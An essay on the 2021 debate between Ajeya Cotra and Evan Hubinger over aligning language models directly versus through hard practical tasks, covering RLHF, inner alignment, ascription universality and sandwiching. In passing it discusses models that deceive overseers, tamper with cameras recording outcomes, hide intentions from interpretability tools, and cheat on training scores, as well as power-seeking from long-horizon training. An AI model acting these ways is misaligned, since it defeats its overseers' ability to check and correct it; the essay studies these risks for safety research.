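# Aligning language models directly, or through practical tasks: which research strategy yields more insight?

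## The 2021 exchange and the terms of the dispute

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Much of it now deals with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher studying how to align one can pick a general property an aligned model should have, such as answering questions honestly, and look for methods that produce it. Or she can pick a hard practical job, such as giving medical advice, try to get a model to do it as well as it can, and expect to learn about alignment along the way. People who worry about the same long-run problem disagree about which approach yields more insight.

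Ajeya Cotra and Evan Hubinger debated this question in writing in the first days of March 2021. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had circulated a draft essay, "The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models". She defined a narrowly superhuman model as one that is, or could be, better than some relevant group of people at a particular task. The group need not be experts. She thought GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, could probably give better advice about an illness than strangers on Reddit would. She proposed that alignment researchers take such models and work out how to get them to use their full abilities to help people. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, commented on the draft, as did his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Cotra replied, and Rob Bensinger,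 also of MIRI, published the whole exchange.

### Language models and human feedback

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. GPT-3 learned a good deal of medicine this way, because many web pages discuss it. Yet someone who typed in a list of symptoms would not reliably get the best advice GPT-3 could produce. Training had favoured likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a worried question on the internet is a reply from another user, who may know very little. Cotra compared this to an improv game that takes its cue from the prompt. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) makes her point in technical terms, stating that predicting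 the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples. These can be demonstrations, which are good answers that people write for the model to imitate, but this is awkward if the model may know more than the writers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people only have to judge answers. As *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) describes it, annotators compare different outputs for the same input and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score any output. The developers then tune the language model to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty that keeps its predictions close to those of the original model. They include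 the penalty because optimizing too hard for the score leads to strange, unreadable text that the reward model still rates highly.

For medical advice, the annotators would read two replies to a question about a child's fever, for example, and choose one. The result depends on how well they choose. Cotra started from this weakness, asking how people could get the best health advice out of GPT-3 when they understood less about illness than GPT-3 did, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

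### Outer and inner alignment

Suppose the annotators like confident, comforting replies. The reward model will learn to give such replies high scores, and the language model that does best in training will be one that comforts people, including some who need to go to hospital. Researchers call this a failure of outer alignment because the training goal itself is wrong. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the outer alignment problem as making sure that the training goal captures what the programmers intend.

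Now suppose the annotators are excellent doctors and every score is correct. The model could still learn a different goal that earns the same scores, such as agreeing with whoever is assessing it. Nobody would see a difference during training, but the two goals could lead to different advice later, when a patient is at home and there is no assessor. This is the problem of inner alignment. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Hubinger and his co-authors with first defining it, in that same 2019 paper. They reasoned that developers control the training goal but select models only by their outputs on the training data, so developers do not directly control any goal that forms inside the model. The strict definition covers what they called a mesa-optimizer, a learned model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that best meet its own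 objective.

The distinction between outer and inner alignment came up in the comments on Cotra's draft. She had written that Go posed no real alignment problem for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, because winning and losing give an exact training signal. Yudkowsky pointed out that an exact signal does not solve inner alignment, and Cotra revised the sentence to rule out only an outer alignment problem. Health advice, by contrast, has no exact training signal. Her sample projects mostly dealt with the outer problem, although she could imagine good projects on the inner one too.

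Hubinger has since used both terms more loosely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in late 2025 from a memo to colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, he describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they continue to do so where nobody can check. He judged that researchers had already encountered the inner problem in practice, though only in an easy form, and had not really encountered the outer one.

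### What Hubinger claimed

Hubinger read the draft with the goal of "ascription universality" in mind. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on human feedback, had been using the term in his writing for an overseer that knows everything the model knows. Hubinger described a universal model as one that tells you everything it knows. He thought this was an important problem and saw no reason to approach it indirectly. He would much rather see someone work on getting GPT-3 to give truthful answers than on getting it to give good medical advice.

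The two projects overlap a great deal, since a medical adviser that misleads people is useless and a truthful model will have to answer medical questions. But the two teams would count different results as success. If GPT-3's answers accurately reflected what it had absorbed about skin rashes, including the fact that it had absorbed very little, the truthfulness team could be pleased but the medical team would still lack a useful adviser. If the medical team instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of replies by dermatologists and added a rule that refers anything alarming to a doctor, it may well end up with a good adviser without learning how to get a model to disclose what it knows.

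"Truthful" is slightly ambiguous. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, from October 2021, distinguishes truthful systems, which avoid saying false things, from honest ones, which accurately report what they believe. A model that has learned from web forums that a useless folk remedy works, and says so, is honest but not truthful. Hubinger used both words for the project he preferred, but his interest in universality places it closer to honesty.

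Late in the conversation, he said that working on downstream tasks in the hope of learning how to align language models felt "less direct—and thus less likely to yield good insights by default" than working on aligning them directly.

In machine learning, a "downstream" task is a concrete job that someone gives a model after its general training, such as advising patients, summarizing books or writing code. Hubinger also used the word in its ordinary sense. In that sense, good medical advice is downstream of alignment because it depends on the model trying to help, as well as on many other things.

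"Directly" describes the stated goal of the research, so direct work can still involve tasks. Hubinger said in the same thread that alignment cannot be wholly separated from a task, and that an alignment researcher may reasonably have one in mind. The truthfulness team could spend a month only on medical questions and still be working directly, if its goal was to get truthful answers rather than to build a working medical adviser.

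An "insight" is best read as a method or finding that helps make models do what people intend and that holds beyond the case where someone found it. For example, a way for lay annotators to catch errors that normally only a specialist would notice is an insight if it works outside medicine, whereas getting GPT-3 to ask for the patient's age only improves one adviser. Read this way, Hubinger's claim is considerably narrower, because Cotra also expected task work to produce practical know-how and tools, and more trustworthy AI assistants in the years before far more powerful systems arrive. Hubinger gave these benefits less weight because he thought they would probably come about anyway. In a footnote to the published essay, Cotra guessed that finding or verifying long-term solutions would make up between a third and three-quarters of the value. A reader could therefore accept Hubinger's claim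 and still prefer Cotra's programme.

"By default" describes what happens when researchers follow the stated goal without making a special effort to keep the work relevant to alignment. Hubinger was thinking about what people would do after hearing a short pitch. A careful research lead could keep a medical project focused on general questions, but that safeguard would be separate from the goal.

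Hubinger was comparing the two strategies. If two equally able teams had the same budget and a year each, one working on truthful answers and the other on medical advice, he would expect the truthfulness team to learn more about alignment. He did not say that the medical team would learn nothing, and his view allows for it to learn more in some years. He also wrote that the indirect route "feels" less direct, a judgement for which he offered no data.

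How much a team learns about alignment depends on the share of its time spent on alignment problems, multiplied by how much it learns per hour of that work. In an invented example, if the medical team spends a fifth of its time on alignment and the truthfulness team spends four-fifths, the medical team has to learn four times as much per hour of alignment work to learn as much overall. Neither Hubinger nor Cotra put it this way, but Hubinger worried mostly about the share of time, while Cotra's reply was largely about how much researchers learn per hour. She thought they learn most when a model can outdo the people supervising it, and that hard tasks create that situation.

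### Where the exchange ended

Cotra and Hubinger came closer to agreement as the exchange went on. Cotra explained that she used usefulness to test whether alignment researchers had picked a hard enough problem, and that she did not want them to build products. A model that answered a wide range of questions well and honestly would pass her test. Hubinger granted that a call for honest answers might lead people to correct mistakes that anyone can spot, without reaching the cases where a model knows more than its supervisors. He said he had not considered this before and that it left him more convinced that her idea was a good one.

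Cotra and Hubinger also both admired "Learning to summarize from human feedback", a 2020 paper in which Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Cotra liked it because the model was much more useful than raw GPT-3 but still nothing like a product. Hubinger saw it as fairly open-ended research on getting a model to do something helpful, with summaries as the test case. He wrote that perhaps they just agreed.

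Cotra and Hubinger did not fully agree. Cotra maintained that getting a model to use all its faculties to help people is aligning it, so she saw no gap between working on such tasks and working on alignment. Hubinger replied that the tasks need some alignment and a lot of other work too. They also disagreed about slogans. He thought "solve specific task X" would draw people into X-specific work. Cotra answered that her slogan was "align narrowly superhuman models", which he called a good pitch to try, though he still expected it to produce a lot of useless product engineering. She feared that "make GPT-3 honest" would lead people to eliminate particular lies. Hubinger was not committed to that wording and hoped someone would find a better one. When Cotra published the essay, she named getting language models to answer questions honestly as the most plausible rival pitch, credited Hubinger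 among others for it, and rejected it as too narrow.

Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, invited proposals on both strategies in its October 2021 call, which listed "Techniques for enhancing human feedback" and "Truthful and honest AI" as separate directions. A forum edition of the call, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* by abergal (2021), lists Cotra as a co-author of the part on human feedback. Open Philanthropy later recommended $15,700,072 in grants, a total that also covers work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside models) and on measuring risks. Hubinger has kept to his preference. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he still thought the field needed "introspective honesty", by which he means training models to report their real intentions and knowledge.

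The dispute is about four questions, and evidence can help answer all of them. The first is how much of a task project is alignment work. In building a good medical adviser, for example, some hours go into getting the model to try to help, and the rest go into medicine and engineering. The second is what direct work achieves in practice. A truthfulness team might finish its year with a model that avoids some well-known falsehoods and little else. The third is whether a method or finding from one task or model holds on another. If a way of supervising medical advice also works for computer code, the medical team has produced something general. The fourth is how researchers measure progress. The medical team can ask doctors whether the advice is good, but the truthfulness team has to establish what information a model has before it can judge whether the model's answers reflect it.

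## The case for aligning language models directly

Hubinger's main objection to practical projects was the amount of engineering they involve. In the March 2021 comment thread with Bensinger, Yudkowsky and Cotra, he guessed that most of the effort on building something useful would go into work with little bearing on alignment. To turn GPT-3 into a good medical adviser, for example, a team might have to collect current drug guidelines, teach the model to ask about age and pregnancy, and decide which symptoms require a hospital visit. This work would improve the advice, but a team that moved on to legal advice would have to redo most of it.

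The amount of product work depends on how useful the model has to be. Hubinger was most confident in his argument when it applied to systems meant for real users, whether or not anyone sold them. He allowed that Cotra's distinction between her proposal and commercial work might reduce the problem somewhat. The summarization paper they both admired left out a good deal of product work, such as collecting demonstrations from expert writers and hard-coding rules of thumb. His argument therefore applies mainly to projects that aim closer to a finished product than that paper did.

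He also thought practical projects slow research down. A team studying truthfulness can try a technique on a few hundred questions, see it fail, and try another the next week. A team that has to deliver a medical adviser must keep fine-tuning the model for medicine, and Hubinger expected this to leave little room for quick, open-ended trials. The need to deliver may also affect which results a team pursues. If a technique reveals why the model misleads people but makes its advice worse, the medical team has had a setback, even though the truthfulness team would have learned something from the same result. Quick trials are of little use, however, unless the truthfulness team can tell which ones worked, and Hubinger did not discuss how it would do so.

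Hubinger also worried that people told to "solve task X" might settle for fixes that only help with that task. Suppose the medical team could improve its adviser equally with a list of alarming symptoms or with a new way for lay annotators to catch a model's mistakes. The list is quicker to produce, and the instruction gives the team no reason to prefer the new method, even though only the method could help with other tasks. Hubinger thought that an instruction to make GPT-3 honest was less likely to have this effect.

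His last argument was an analogy with Go. He wrote that people who tackle the game with general methods learn a lot about AI as a whole, while those who rely on features of Go learn very little. He gave no examples, but the history of computer Go has both kinds of work. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and DeepMind later applied a version of the same method to chess and shogi. Many earlier programs relied on hand-coded patterns of stones, which were useless for any other game.

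The Go analogy supports Hubinger's position less than his other arguments do. Go is a very specific task, yet research on it was instructive when the method was general. A medical project could be instructive in the same way. Cotra agreed that researchers should look for general techniques and use tasks as case studies, so on this point she and Hubinger differed mainly over how often researchers would do so.

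### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these arguments combine. It is only an illustration, and neither Hubinger nor Cotra proposed it:

expected insight = number of experiments × share of each experiment that concerns alignment × chance that a lesson transfers × value of the lesson

A lesson transfers if it holds on another task or model. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a truthfulness team and a medical team each have 240 working days. The truthfulness team runs 40 experiments of six days each, and the medical team runs 10 experiments of 24 days each. Four-fifths of the truthfulness team's work concerns alignment, compared with one-fifth of the medical team's. A lesson has a 50% chance of transferring if it comes from the truthfulness team and a 25% chance if it comes from the medical team. Each lesson that transfers is worth one unit.

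| Factor | Truthful answers | Medical advice | Argument that affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 40 | 10 | Slower iteration |
| Share that concerns alignment | 0.8 | 0.2 | Domain engineering |
| Chance of transfer | 0.5 | 0.25 | "Solve task X"; Go |
| Value of a lesson | 1 | 1 | None |
| Expected insight | 16 | 0.5 | |

The truthfulness team's 32-fold lead counts the medical engineering twice. Hubinger blamed the medical team's slower iteration on fine-tuning for the task, which also partly explains why alignment is a smaller share of its work. The medical team spends a fifth of a 24-day experiment on alignment, and the truthfulness team spends four-fifths of a six-day experiment, which is 4.8 days in both cases. The two teams therefore do the same amount of alignment work in each experiment, but the medical team runs a quarter as many. If the engineering is counted only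 once, the medical team's total rises to 2 and the truthfulness team's lead falls to a factor of eight. The full factor of 32 would require a separate source of delay for the medical team, such as an 18-day wait for doctors to assess the result after six days of work on each experiment.

The medical team can also improve its position by using only general methods, as the better research on Go did. If its lessons then become as likely to transfer as the other team's, that team's lead falls to four.

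None of Hubinger's four arguments is about how much a lesson is worth. Even if he was right about everything else, the medical team would learn more if its average lesson were worth more than eight of the truthfulness team's. The medical team would also learn more if the truthfulness team's lessons were worth only a tenth of a unit each, which could happen if an honesty goal attracted easy work, as Cotra feared.

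### Ascription universality

Hubinger told Cotra that he had trouble seeing what valuable lessons a useful model would teach researchers, apart from those about ascription universality. In short, ascription universality means that a model gives you all the information it has, but Christiano's definition in *Towards formalizing universality* is more demanding.

Christiano's definition compares an overseer that answers questions with some other computation, such as a neural network. The overseer could be a debate between two AI systems in front of a human judge. We can learn what the overseer believes by asking it. The other computation may answer dishonestly, or not answer questions at all, so Christiano considered every reasonable way of inferring beliefs from what it does. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves how much it believes a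 pawn is worth. A way of inferring beliefs is reasonable, roughly, if it does not itself do the hard work of arriving at those beliefs.

Suppose GPT-3 mentions a dangerous drug interaction when it continues a pharmacology textbook but leaves it out when it continues a forum post. We can reasonably say that GPT-3 knows about the interaction, so an overseer that meets Christiano's standard has to know about it too.

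Christiano then needed to define what it means for the overseer to be better informed. He could not require it to be more accurate on every question, because even someone who learns a true fact will become less accurate about some things. He based the definition on trust instead. Let E stand for the expectations of some observer, such as a developer, E₁ for those of the overseer, and E₂ for those inferred from the network. In the observer's eyes, the overseer "epistemically dominates" the network if

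E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer finds out about what the overseer and the network believe, her best estimate of X is the estimate she expects from the overseer. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a rash is dangerous, while the network's behaviour implies 40%. The observer should still say 10%, because she trusts the overseer to have taken into account whatever led the network to 40%.

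No single overseer can dominate every computation, because there is always a more sophisticated computation. Christiano asked for a family of overseers that grow more powerful as the computation does, each ideally only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. A family that dominates every computation is ascription universal. In the practical version, the overseer can also use the computation as a hint. For example, AI debaters might share a network's internal values throughout its training.

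Developers could expect such an overseer not to be tricked, because unlike human annotators, it would know at least as much as the model it judges. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI system proposes a computer design with a backdoor that would let an attacker take over the computer. If the backdoor would work, the overseer knows about it.

Christiano thought the hardest computations to oversee were those that work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose developers search through many programs and keep one because it predicts well. If the program reasons from rules, such as "Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying", an overseer can check the rules against the data and follow the reasoning. If it simulates every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob, the overseer also has to work out what the atoms imply about the two people. A program might even reason in a way completely alien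 to people, and the overseer would have to discover what its internal numbers stand for. Christiano did not think any of the practical schemes he listed would be universal without further ideas. He called his definition of universality preliminary and noted that it depends on who the observer is.

Hubinger proposed a different version of universality in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). He asked whether a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other way of attributing beliefs to the system, which makes universality a formal version of honesty. Christiano replied in a comment that this differed a little from his own definition but was probably the better approach in the long run.

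Hubinger also described how a test for universality could go wrong. Suppose a deceptive system were replaced with a huge table listing the answer it would have given to every question. The table would give the same deceptive answers, but anyone who looked inside it would find no deceptive reasoning, because that took place when the table was made. Training could produce something similar in a real model. Hubinger concluded that researchers may need to understand the training process as well as the finished model, which would make the direct project considerably harder.

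Cotra thought it pretty likely that what Christiano was attempting was impossible, and Hubinger agreed. He still expected researchers to learn a lot from finding out how far it was possible, so a direct project could be worthwhile even if it failed. Cotra had other doubts about focusing on universality. She thought most people did not understand the concept well enough to know whether they were testing it. She also found it plausible that universality would turn out not to be a problem and that the main difficulty would lie elsewhere, in which case a team working directly on it would be working on the wrong problem. The case for direct work depends on choosing the right target, and in 2021 the target Hubinger cared about most had no settled definition.

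Cotra still wanted Christiano to continue this kind of research, and in December 2021 she co-authored a report with him and Xu on a closely related problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers a model that predicts what cameras will show if someone carries out a given plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may know this even though the footage it predicts looks fine. ARC, the research organization that published the report, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano's example of Alice and Bob raises the same difficulty.

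### Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky also wanted researchers to address the underlying problem, but he did not object to using medicine as the example. GPT-3 clearly contained a lot of medical knowledge, he wrote, and nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He hoped researchers would find this knowledge inside the model and get the model to use it. He was less hopeful about treating the model as a black box and using a training signal to improve its outputs, as RLHF does. Hubinger agreed, and called research on the transparency of language models the most valuable direction within standard machine learning.

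Yudkowsky's and Hubinger's positions differ, and some projects would satisfy only one of them. Rewarding GPT-3 for answers that seem honest, without looking inside it, would be direct in Hubinger's sense but would still use the black-box approach that Yudkowsky distrusted. If a team built a medical adviser by locating the model's knowledge of medicine and making the model draw on it, Yudkowsky would have much of what he wanted, but Hubinger might still object to the time spent on drug guidelines.

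Yudkowsky preferred to look inside models partly because he was worried about deception. He expected a model to become capable of manipulating people through its behaviour before it could hide its thoughts from tools that examine its internals. The tools would therefore keep giving warnings after the model's behaviour had become misleading, though he feared that developers in a race would ignore them. Hubinger instead wanted to use the tools during training to prevent a model from ever actively trying to trick developers, because he thought that by then they would already have lost. Cotra was wary of selecting models for looking good on the available tools. Hubinger accepted that this could make the tools less reliable but considered the risk manageable.

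Yudkowsky advised describing the research problem crisply and leaving the method open. He reckoned that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well, so a funder who asks for one particular idea will probably be disappointed. He suggested asking for a better way than prompt engineering (careful wording of the model's input) to get GPT-3 to use its medical knowledge. The method should need less human labour as models grow, and should not leave users wondering whether the model will imitate an internet troll. Cotra largely agreed and edited her draft to prescribe less.

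His estimate also strengthens Hubinger's argument about speed. If every experiment tests a new idea with an independent 5% chance of working, the 40 experiments in the illustrative model have an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, compared with 40% for the medical team's 10 experiments.

Yudkowsky was fairly positive about Cotra's proposal as a whole, and described his point about leaving the method open as the closest thing he had to a disagreement with the draft. He wrote that if Open Philanthropy did not fund a proposal that looked as good as "Learning to summarize", he would approach other funders and might even have MIRI pay for it. He thought that paper had found a more efficient way to apply pressure from outside the model, without looking inside it.

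He also saw some value in testing whether a method can stop a system from fooling gullible people, with less gullible people checking the results. But he warned that a method could pass such a test and later fail. The model in the test may be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, for example, or the test may closely resemble the training. He wanted researchers to list such conditions when they reported a success.

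### Hubinger's later priorities

Hubinger now leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he listed nine kinds of work that he thought the hard parts of alignment require, none of which is a practical task for a model to do well. They include interpretability, scalable oversight (supervising models whose work people cannot check unaided), better predictions of how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, and the introspective honesty already mentioned.

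Some of his reasons resemble those he gave in 2021, when he argued that direct work allows faster feedback. In 2025 he was concerned that researchers would lose their feedback altogether, because people will find it harder to judge a more capable model by its behaviour. He thought interpretability might prevent this, because a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but it is less clear that it will get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. He also recommended testing remedies on models built with known flaws, so that researchers can tell whether a remedy has worked.

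Hubinger still wanted to train models for honesty directly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some researchers hope that this text will reveal what a model intends. Hubinger thought it might when a model cannot do the task without writing its intentions down. Otherwise, he argued, the text would reveal them only if training happened to have that effect, so it would be better to train models to report their intentions.

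Hubinger took a similar view of the plan to have AI systems do alignment research. He supports it but argued that people should work on the hard problems themselves in the meantime. The research will probably still need a lot of human involvement when those problems come up, and developers may have to solve some of them just to align the AI researcher. People who have never worked on them will also struggle to tell whether the AI researcher is doing well, and a race between developers may leave the AI too little time. He wanted developers to focus on automating research into the hard problems, much as in 2021 he had wanted people to work on alignment itself.

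In his later thinking, Hubinger treats practical tasks mostly as a source of danger. At the beginning of 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25% chance of a catastrophic problem from training a model by trial and error to get results in the world over long periods, as it would need to do to run a company. Such tasks reward a model for acquiring resources and power. In 2025 he still considered this the most worrying possibility, and he wanted to study it in constructed test cases before it arose in ordinary models. To do so, researchers would probably have to train a model on a long practical task. This fits his 2021 remark that an alignment researcher may have a task in mind, since they would be studying how the training affects the model and would not need the company to succeed.

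He also reported that training in environments used for Anthropic's commercial models had led to serious misalignment when the models learned to cheat on the scoring. Practical training can therefore expose an important alignment problem, though his 2021 arguments gave little reason to expect this.

Hubinger's 2025 essay does not compare direct work with downstream tasks again, but the priorities it lists suggest that he still prefers research aimed at alignment itself. He no longer treats universality as the main thing to learn about. Getting models to report what they know is now one of several goals, and much of the list is about predicting or detecting misalignment in models that may be hiding it.

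## The case for hard practical tasks

Hubinger divides a practical project into alignment work and everything else. Cotra counts more of the project as alignment. In the March 2021 exchange, she told him that alignment means a model trying to do what we want. On this definition, a model has to be trying to do something in particular, and she did not understand how anyone could separate alignment entirely from tasks. She wrote that we will eventually want models that try to run companies and countries the way we want, and before that, models that try to be good personal and research assistants. She thought researchers should start with the hardest tasks they could get a model to try to do, ideally ones it could already do better than they could.

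Cotra's definition leaves some work outside alignment. GPT-3 could try to advise a patient well and still give bad advice because the right drug came onto the market after its training. Adding information about the drug to its training data would improve the advice without changing what the model was trying to do. Cotra accepted that a useful product needs a lot of such work, but she wanted alignment researchers to skip it. She wanted them to train the model with human feedback and work out what help the people giving that feedback needed.

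Under her usefulness test, Cotra would guess that a problem had been too easy if the finished model was neither valuable nor at least interesting. But people can build something useful, such as a spelling checker, without learning much about alignment, so she needed other criteria as well.

### Choosing a task

Cotra described a suitable project in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), though she was less sure of the details than of the general idea. She thought the task should be "fuzzy", meaning that no score a computer can calculate captures what people want. Advice, stories, translations and research summaries are fuzzy. She guessed that driving mostly is not, because a developer can write down much of how to drive well, such as keeping a distance from other cars, staying in the middle of the lane and accelerating smoothly.

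The model should also have some ability that it is not using. GPT-3 seemed to qualify in medicine because it gave good health advice in response to some prompts but not others. Cotra wanted researchers to fine-tune an existing model of this kind, preferably one with far more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). She wanted to close the gap between what a model can do and what it does for its users, so making a model larger did not count, because that increases what it can do. Training GPT-4 would not have counted for the same reason, and also because predicting the next token is not a fuzzy goal.

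Researchers would then pick people to train the model, such as workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They would look for a procedure that lets these people train the model to do the task better than they could themselves, and ideally better than they could recognize without help. The procedure should not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject, which rules out a hand-written list of alarming symptoms. Researchers should also be able to argue, or show by experiment, that the human effort would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times larger, or if each answer took 10 or 100 times as long to judge. Finally, they should study how the trained model behaves and deal with any problems, such as lying.

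Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. The summarization paper that she and Hubinger admired came closest. Its model wrote better summaries than Reddit users had, but the paid annotators could still judge them. The researchers got better feedback from the annotators by training them, checking their work and asking them easier questions, which Cotra considered modest but real progress. She thought the method was general enough to try on much harder tasks, although the paper did not explicitly argue that it would scale.

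Go fails her criteria because it has an exact training signal. AlphaGo Zero probably plays moves that the best professionals could not reliably recognize as good, but no person has to judge them. This also limits Hubinger's analogy between alignment research and research on Go. Researchers can test a new general method on Go by counting wins, but they have no such count when they test a new way of supervising medical advice, and they may not be able to tell good advice from advice that sounds good.

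### Sandwiching

To address this difficulty, Cotra proposed an experimental design she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group train the model as well as the more capable group could. In one of her examples, people who cannot program train a model to write code. In another, people who know only one language, perhaps with a dictionary, train a model to translate.

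The design also works for medical advice, provided that the model knows more than most people and less than doctors. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers make three copies of GPT-3. Doctors train one copy by writing answers for it to imitate and by comparing its outputs. Lay annotators train the other two, one without help and one with assistance. Without help, they tend to reward confident replies. Independent doctors then read each copy's answers to a set of new questions.

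| Who trained the copy | Answers that doctors accept |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 80% |
| Lay annotators without help | 50% |
| Lay annotators with help | 71% |

The help has closed 70% of the gap between the unaided annotators and the doctors, or 21 of 30 percentage points. Cotra expected useful help to combine several methods. Another model could explain medical terms, or find and summarize research. Researchers could break a difficult judgement into smaller questions and share them among many people. The model could give its reasons in terms a lay reader can follow. Researchers could also train the annotators and learn to tell their good judgements from their mistakes.

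The remaining nine points represent advice that doctors can get out of GPT-3 but assisted lay annotators cannot. Researchers know about this shortfall only because they can compare the annotators with doctors. The comparison is a little unfair to the annotators, since the doctors' written answers may also teach the model medicine it did not know, and helping annotators judge answers would not make up for that.

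In a comment on Cotra's essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth predicted that many readers would miss the requirement that makes sandwiching interesting. Neither the experts nor any data from them can be used in the training that the method is meant to improve. Cotra agreed and said she should have emphasized this more. If the researchers had used doctors' explanations to train the model that explains medical terms, some of the improvement from 50% to 71% would have come from the doctors, and the researchers would have learned little about how to supervise a model in a field where nobody is expert enough to provide such explanations.

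The doctors' expertise can also influence the training through their ratings, if the researchers try 200 kinds of help and keep whichever one the doctors rate highest. Yudkowsky set a similar limit on his proposed test with gullible people, which he thought would be a fair check only if the researchers did not try too many times or use too capable a system.

Once a model is better than every expert, there is no group of more capable people to compare it with. Cotra hoped that a method would still work at that point if it had worked in several subjects and for people with different levels of skill. She saw no particular reason for it to fail just as the model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. Yudkowsky was less confident, for the reasons given earlier.

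She also suggested ways to check, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. Researchers could have professional analysts and ordinary people each train a copy, giving both groups the best help available. If the help is good enough, the trainers' own expertise should no longer matter, and the two copies should behave alike. They could also compare a copy trained on people's judgements with one trained on what prices did over the following year. Cotra wanted to use such outcomes only to check methods. She feared that developers who relied on them in training would eventually face systems able to tamper with the cameras and sensors that record the outcomes.

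Sandwiching was slow to catch on. About 20 months after the essay appeared, a reviewer found little sandwiching work, although a small industry had grown up around using RLHF to get particular behaviours from language models. The reviewer knew of one major follow-up, by Sam Bowman's group, which was working on an artificial version of the design, and suspected that few researchers wanted to handicap their own models for the sake of understanding. This fits Hubinger's worry about what people do by default, since they were quicker to take up the part of Cotra's programme that makes models useful than the part that makes the problem hard.

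### The objection to "make GPT-3 honest"

Cotra had a similar worry about Hubinger's preferred project. She thought the interesting challenge was getting GPT-3 to add something to what people can do, and that a call for honesty was more likely to produce "ho hum work on correcting errors humans can notice pretty easily themselves".

Suppose GPT-3 generates the claim that antibiotics cure colds. Most annotators can mark this wrong, or look it up in a minute. A truthfulness team could work through hundreds of these mistakes and report steady progress without ever reaching harder questions, such as whether two rarely combined drugs are safe to take together. GPT-3 may have learned from a relevant case report that no annotator has read. An annotator who sees "probably safe" cannot tell whether the answer comes from such a report or imitates a careless forum post. Cotra wanted researchers to work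 on such cases because they will be normal once models are more capable than their supervisors.

She made the same criticism of other work that aims to stop models from doing bad things, such as using racist slurs or confidently misclassifying an image. She considered that work valuable, but most of it did not involve tasks that people find hard to supervise. She also doubted that it was more neglected than her own proposal, because a larger academic field already studied reliability and companies need their products to be reliable. Another disadvantage of focusing on honesty was that it covered only language models that answer questions. This would exclude having people who cannot program train a model to write code, a project she expected to be informative.

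Hubinger conceded the point about easy errors, but he still hoped to see the work described in a way that emphasized superhuman cases and aimed at alignment itself. Asking researchers to get GPT-3 to report what it knows on questions its annotators cannot answer, for instance, would seem to satisfy both him and Cotra. Cotra's objection is strongest against the slogan "make GPT-3 honest". It is weaker against ascription universality, which interested Hubinger because it concerns what a model knows and its overseer does not.

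In the illustrative model from the previous section, her objection means that the truthfulness team's lessons are worth less. That team's smallest lead was a factor of four, which disappears if its average lesson is worth less than a quarter of the medical team's. If correcting an easy error is worth a tenth as much as learning about a hard case, this happens when more than five-sixths of the truthfulness team's lessons come from easy errors. A medical team that followed Cotra's advice and skipped the product work would also spend a larger share of its time on alignment, so a smaller proportion of easy errors would be enough to erase the lead.

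### What Cotra expected to gain

Cotra thought her programme could reduce the danger from far more powerful AI by giving researchers practical know-how, giving people better AI assistants before superintelligence arrived, and possibly helping someone find or test a lasting solution to alignment.

Cotra thought the know-how mattered because she expected any successful approach based on machine learning to rely on human demonstrations or feedback, probably with AI tools to help people judge. Success could then depend on mundane details, such as which annotators developers hire, how much practice the annotators get, what questions they answer and how developers combine conflicting judgements. She expected people to work most of this out eventually, but thought doing so earlier and better could matter a lot if powerful AI came soon. Some of the know-how also counts as alignment insight, since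 a good rule for combining annotators' judgements of medical advice, for example, may work just as well for legal advice.

Better assistants would be valuable even if nobody learned anything general from making them. If developers make each generation of models as helpful as it can be, people will have more trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research assistance when the next generation arrives. Cotra also thought this would help people with goals that are hard to measure, such as scientists, keep up with people who want clicks or money, whose goals are easier to train a model for.

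The search for a lasting solution is most relevant to Hubinger's claim about insight. Researchers who work on large models can test theorists' proposals, such as Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. In that proposal, a person working with many copies of a model produces better answers than either could alone, and developers train the next model on those answers. Cotra also thought practical researchers might find solutions that theorists would miss. Theorists were mostly looking for an algorithm that would work even if models generalized from their training in nearly the worst possible way. She thought it very plausible that no such algorithm exists, but that some method works given how models actually learn.

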